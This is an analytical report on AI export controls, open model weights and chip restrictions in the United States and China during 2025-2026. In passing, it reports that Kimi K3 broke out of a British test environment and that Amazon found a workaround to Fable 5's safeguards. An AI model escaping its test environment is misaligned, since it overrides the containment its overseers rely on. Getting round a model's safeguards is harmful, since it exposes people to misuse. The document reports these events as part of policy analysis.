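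The United States leads a different kind of coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, chips, machinery and data centres that AI needs. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and describes WAICO as a counterweight to it. Pax Silica's main attraction is access to hardware that China cannot yet match, while WAICO offers training and a say in making rules, alongside Chinese models that anyone can download.

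A government can use different coalitions' technology for different purposes. Japan and Singapore belong to Pax Silica, but national projects in both countries use Chinese weights. India belongs to both Pax Silica and BRICS, one of the groups in which China plans to set up cooperation centres. Membership does not determine who can download K3, so the coalitions probably affect adoption more than they affect access to weights.

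Competition for these countries could still speed the spread of AI, because each side has a reason to offer cheaper machines, training or models than the other. It could also tie countries to one supplier. Huawei, for example, sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa, so a customer may come to depend on Huawei's machines even though the weights are free. In June 2026, American restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models gave governments a reason to prefer weights that no one can withdraw. The coalitions' effect, if any, on what countries use will be easier to judge once WAICO has operated for a few years. If its members adopt Chinese models no faster than similar countries outside it, price, language and available chips will have mattered more than membership.

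## Government controls on models and how developers responded

The United States tried to control the export of model weights before China did. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, traces this threshold to an executive order of 2023. The department exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, because foreigners could already download something better. Software companies had made a similar argument about encryption in the 1990s.

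The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. It would probably have mainly affected where American companies could store weights abroad. The leading developers sell access to their best models but keep the weights, and the rule left foreign customers free to buy that access.

In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, the less restricted model behind it, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had earlier found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon thought gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic responded to the order by shutting off every customer, presumably because it could not reliably tell which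 were foreign. The company said the workarounds were simple and that other public models had similar ones.

Two weeks after the 12 June order, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement altogether. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked having the government choose his customers.

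The order worked quickly because both models ran on machines that Anthropic controlled. It also cut off American users who had done nothing wrong, and it lasted only 18 days. A similar order could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 from the people who downloaded it a month later.

### Chips and the traces they leave

Controls on chips have lasted longer. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States barred sales of the H800 as well in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the weaker H20. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. It approved sales of the stronger H200 in January 2026, then extended the controls to rented overseas data centres in November.

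Evidence published that month suggests why officials worried about rented chips. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that six models from four Chinese companies carry traces of Blackwell, Nvidia's chip generation after the H200. The models are DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, MiniMax's M3 and a model from Ant Group. American companies need a licence to export Blackwell chips to China.

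DePue's method relies on how training begins. A program fills the model with pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but the number of processing units on the chip affects which number goes into which weight. Training then changes most of the weights but leaves a few almost untouched. DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find ones that matched these few weights. On a real B300, a Blackwell chip, he reproduced 461 of the 469 rows he had selected from V4 Flash, 445 of them exactly. An H100, from the older Hopper generation, did not reproduce them.

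The traces identify only the chips on which a developer started a model. The developer could have moved the training elsewhere afterwards, and could have rented the chips abroad without breaking any rule then in force. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results, but he did not name them. By mid-November, no outside team had repeated all the tests on physical chips. If he is right about K3, the White House's claim in July that Moonshot had used Nvidia's newest chips was probably correct, although the traces cannot show whether those chips were in Thailand.

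The latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun had traces of Hopper instead. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed the leading American models by about six months in general ability. If Z.ai trains its models on the same chips it starts them on, a developer can evidently get that close without the newest hardware. Chip controls may still limit how many models a developer can train and how many customers it can serve.

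### Keeping Chinese models out

American officials have also debated restricting Americans' use of Chinese models. Brand and Lambert (2026) reported in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the Department of Homeland Security issued an order in October restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. They found it unclear whether the order covers models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs, such as Nvidia's Nemotron family. A strict reading could therefore exclude some American models from government work.

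In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a much wider ban on importing Chinese AI. The House Republicans' November report also favoured obstructing Chinese open-weight models, though Zuckerberg had argued against blocking them. Sanctions on the developers are another possibility, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists them among the Chinese industry's worries. Sanctions could make it harder for Moonshot to rent chips or collect payments from abroad.

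Whether such a ban could work depends on its purpose. A procurement ban can protect the government's own offices from hidden flaws or dependence on Chinese suppliers, even though anyone can download the files. A ban on hosting would affect far more people, because few customers own the 16 or more chips needed to run K3 themselves. But it would do little to slow the spread of Chinese models to other countries, whose companies could keep hosting them.

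### What would count as an export from China

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and science proposed banning or requiring a licence for exports of 40 more technologies. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that 23 of them concern AI and the rest medicine and solar power. The government would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm.

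China has revised the list several times since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. Now it proposes to add the core technology of the strongest AI models, which includes weights, important saved versions from training, source code, designs, and methods that make training or running a model more efficient. A developer could therefore need a licence to share know-how even if it kept the finished model in China. Other entries cover chip designs and the software that coordinates more than 10,000 AI chips, which is similar to what Linwei Ding took from Google.

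The commerce ministry explained in a published question-and-answer statement that restricted technology is exported when it moves from China to another country. The table applies this explanation to a model that needs a licence.

| What happens to the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer sells answers through a website, app or programming interface | Not an export |
| The developer puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not an export |
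| The developer installs the model abroad on its own cloud | Export, with an automatic licence |
| A foreign customer or cloud company receives unpublished weights | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Someone passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says a developer with an automatic licence could in most cases go ahead as soon as it had reported the export. This would make publication easier than a private sale. A developer would need an ordinary licence to send its model's weights to one foreign bank, but only an automatic one to publish them for everyone, including the bank. If the final rules keep this arrangement, they could encourage some developers to publish weights rather than sell them privately, which would spread the weights more widely.

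Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the automatic licence would not cover prohibited technologies. These include AI systems that write malicious code, adapt it to escape detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government networks. The exemption for technology already in the public domain would apply to such a system once someone had published it, but a developer could not lawfully be the first to do so.

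China's draft would exempt hosted services, whereas the American order in June restricted only access. The exemption would let Chinese developers keep earning income from their foreign customers. Foreign competitors could also keep buying answers, so the draft would do little to prevent them from distilling Chinese models.

The ministry promised more help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July. This preference can matter only when a developer sends a model or its methods to a particular recipient, not when it publishes the weights.

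### Three thresholds

A model's core technology would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten. No Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. The same limit would cover much more of what the leading American developers build, because they have more computing power.

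The parameter test catches large Chinese models that use relatively little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, so

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all 2.8 trillion of its parameters were active, 6 trillion tokens would be enough. A government that counted only operations would therefore miss many of the sparse designs that Chinese developers favour.

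ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai remain below the limit but have models with around one trillion or more. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion, so the test could soon cover many flagship releases. Developers can also easily avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which would give up little performance.

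The top-ten test is the vaguest. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide, and the draft does not specify which organisation's ranking would count. Cheap models could qualify through popularity alone. In the week from 19 October, an updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model there, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. The other four models in the top five were also Chinese, and one of them was free.

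According to Akin, the draft would judge a model at the time of export. A developer that published weights on launch day might escape the top-ten test, because nobody would have ranked the model yet. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for eleven days before releasing its weights, which gave users time to rank it. Unlike a fixed computing threshold, the top-ten test would also keep up with progress. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained two years from now with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would match one trained today with 10²⁶, yet fall well below that threshold.

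Under separate entries, a developer would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent, if the developer also meets conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing the data. The Straits Times treated the data condition and the size threshold as a single combined test, which would cover far fewer models, but ChinaTalk and both law firms read them as separate tests. The final text needs to settle this, because K3 would clearly need a licence if the tests are separate but might not if they are combined.

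### Registration and the unfinished rules

A registration requirement in the October announcement took effect immediately. Companies must register any export of listed technology with the commerce ministry before the export takes place, even if they had already begun the transfer. This applies when they sell the technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. The changes to the list were still a draft, and ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that imposed such a duty at that stage.

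The condition about foreign control seems to have been prompted by the case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities made the companies reverse the deal. Brand and Lambert report that some specialists they trust think the proposal has more to do with preventing such sales than with frontier models.

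Registration is not a licence, and companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On the form, they enter the recipient, destination, purpose and estimated value, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). Those details suit a sale much better than a file that anyone can download. But ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

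DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reported that, according to a 22 October post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, both had also completed the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use overseas. The headline's "approval" is too strong if the companies had only registered. MiniMax told Reuters that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, but the state-linked account did not name any. DeepSeek released its update to V4.1 Flash the day after the announcement, and MiniMax released M3.1 Flash two days after that. If these were among the registered models, the new duty delayed the companies by a few days at most.

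Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued the final rules by early December. Two days after comments closed, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still described the controls as proposals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) did too. A legal website posted it on 3 December, though the firm may have written it earlier. The commerce ministry announced other export controls on 30 November, but Lianhe Zaobao reports that those cover legged robots. Until the final version appears, developers must register but have no firm right to an automatic licence.

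### What followed the draft and what it caused

In mid-November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that several Chinese developers had become more cautious. Most of their examples have plausible explanations other than the draft, though it is easy to conclude from their account that the draft changed the companies' behaviour.

| Developer | What it did | Timing | Other possible reasons |
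|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights | August | It acted two months before the draft |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax | Registered releases | October | None, since the announcement required registration |
| Moonshot AI | Reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | By mid-November | British testers had found that K3 lacked cyber safeguards |
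| Tencent | Removed some cyber functions from Hy4 | Before its release in November | Its chief AI scientist expected models to become capable of real harm |
| Alibaba | Released its latest flagship Qwen without weights | By mid-November | It had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, and it sells cloud services |

The registrations are the only clear effect. The timing of the other responses is hard to interpret because companies knew about the plans before the public did. Officials began work on the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Z.ai might therefore have anticipated the rules in August. Two lawyers who compared the October text with a version from several months earlier said officials had adopted several of the companies' suggestions, so the draft may also partly reflect what developers already intended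 to do.

Chinese and American developers had good reason to become more careful about their models' cyber skills in these months, regardless of what Beijing was planning. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. K3 had broken out of a British test environment. Anthropic had been withholding Mythos Preview from general release since the spring, although no Chinese export rule applied to it.

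Alibaba's decision will be easier to interpret once the final rules are in force. If it then publishes the flagship's weights under an automatic licence, it was probably waiting for legal certainty. If it still keeps them private, income from its cloud business is the more likely explanation. The draft rules evidently did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro, a stronger successor to K3, since DePue included it in his November analysis of published weights.

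Removing cyber skills from a model can slow their spread even if the model's weights are public. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of the training data makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, but cannot eliminate the risk. This protection should be harder to remove than refusals taught to a finished model, because a user would have to supply the missing knowledge as well as undo the refusals. But anyone who wants those skills can use GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published before other developers became more cautious.

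### Whether controls slow the spread

Governments can put pressure on a developer before it publishes a model, on the companies that host the model, and on the supply of chips that run it. Publication permanently removes the first option. The dispute over China's draft is mostly about whether Beijing would ever use that option to stop a release. Brand and Lambert think the public reaction was overblown, since open releases would receive automatic licences. They acknowledge that many specialists in geopolitics disagree, because the government could later use the same system to restrict releases.

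The sceptics seem right about the immediate effect, but even an automatic licence would give the ministry advance notice of each major release. The ministry could then make approval discretionary for the next one without designing a new system. According to ChinaTalk, companies also have an incentive to publish large models before the final rules arrive. If they do, the draft would speed up the spread of weights for a few months.

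Users abroad might stop receiving new weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty this creates for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. In the first full week after the announcement, use of Chinese models on OpenRouter grew by 18 per cent and use of American ones by 29 per cent, although Chinese models still handled about four times as many tokens. A week is too short to judge a rule about future releases, and much of that traffic went to hosted services that the draft would exempt.

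If Chinese developers did stop publishing, others could replace them, as China and Turkey did when the United States refused to sell armed drones. Meta and Amazon have already released large open-weight models, with Washington's encouragement. How long a ban would delay publication depends on how soon the next developer would publish. Suppose Chinese developers would publish a model with a given ability six months after the leading developers reached it, American developers after nine months and developers elsewhere after 24. A Chinese ban alone would delay publication by three months, and an American ban alone would not delay it at all. Together the two bans would delay it by 18 months.

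The example is the best case for parallel controls. It does not require a treaty, since each government could adopt its own rules for its own reasons, and the combined effect would be much larger than the sum of the separate ones. But it depends on having few capable suppliers. If a French or Emirati developer could publish a model with the same ability after ten months, the two bans together would gain only four months. Each government also has a reason to let the other act alone, because its own companies would gain the users that the other side gave up. This competition probably helps explain why Beijing offers automatic licences for open releases and Washington encourages them.

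The two governments' controls now overlap mainly in cyber skills, where their shared interest is most obvious. The Chinese commerce ministry justified its proposed ban on malicious-code systems by saying that non-state groups might obtain them. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected rival powers to cooperate on dangerous abilities for a similar reason. But ChinaTalk thinks the entries on frontier models and chip design are primarily meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, argues that Beijing increasingly treats cyber abilities as strategic assets too. If China mainly wants to protect its technology from foreign competitors, it has less reason to coordinate its controls with the United States.

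Talks between the two governments have produced little on this subject that outsiders can verify. The July meetings in Chengdu ended without firm Chinese commitments on distillation. In October the commerce ministry said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. In explaining the draft, the ministry mentions no understanding with Washington and describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. The consultation closed just before the November APEC meeting in Shenzhen, but the meeting does not appear to have sped up the final rules. As published, the American and Chinese controls are separate national measures, so either government can loosen its own without breaking a promise to the other, as Washington did when it restored access to Fable and Mythos.
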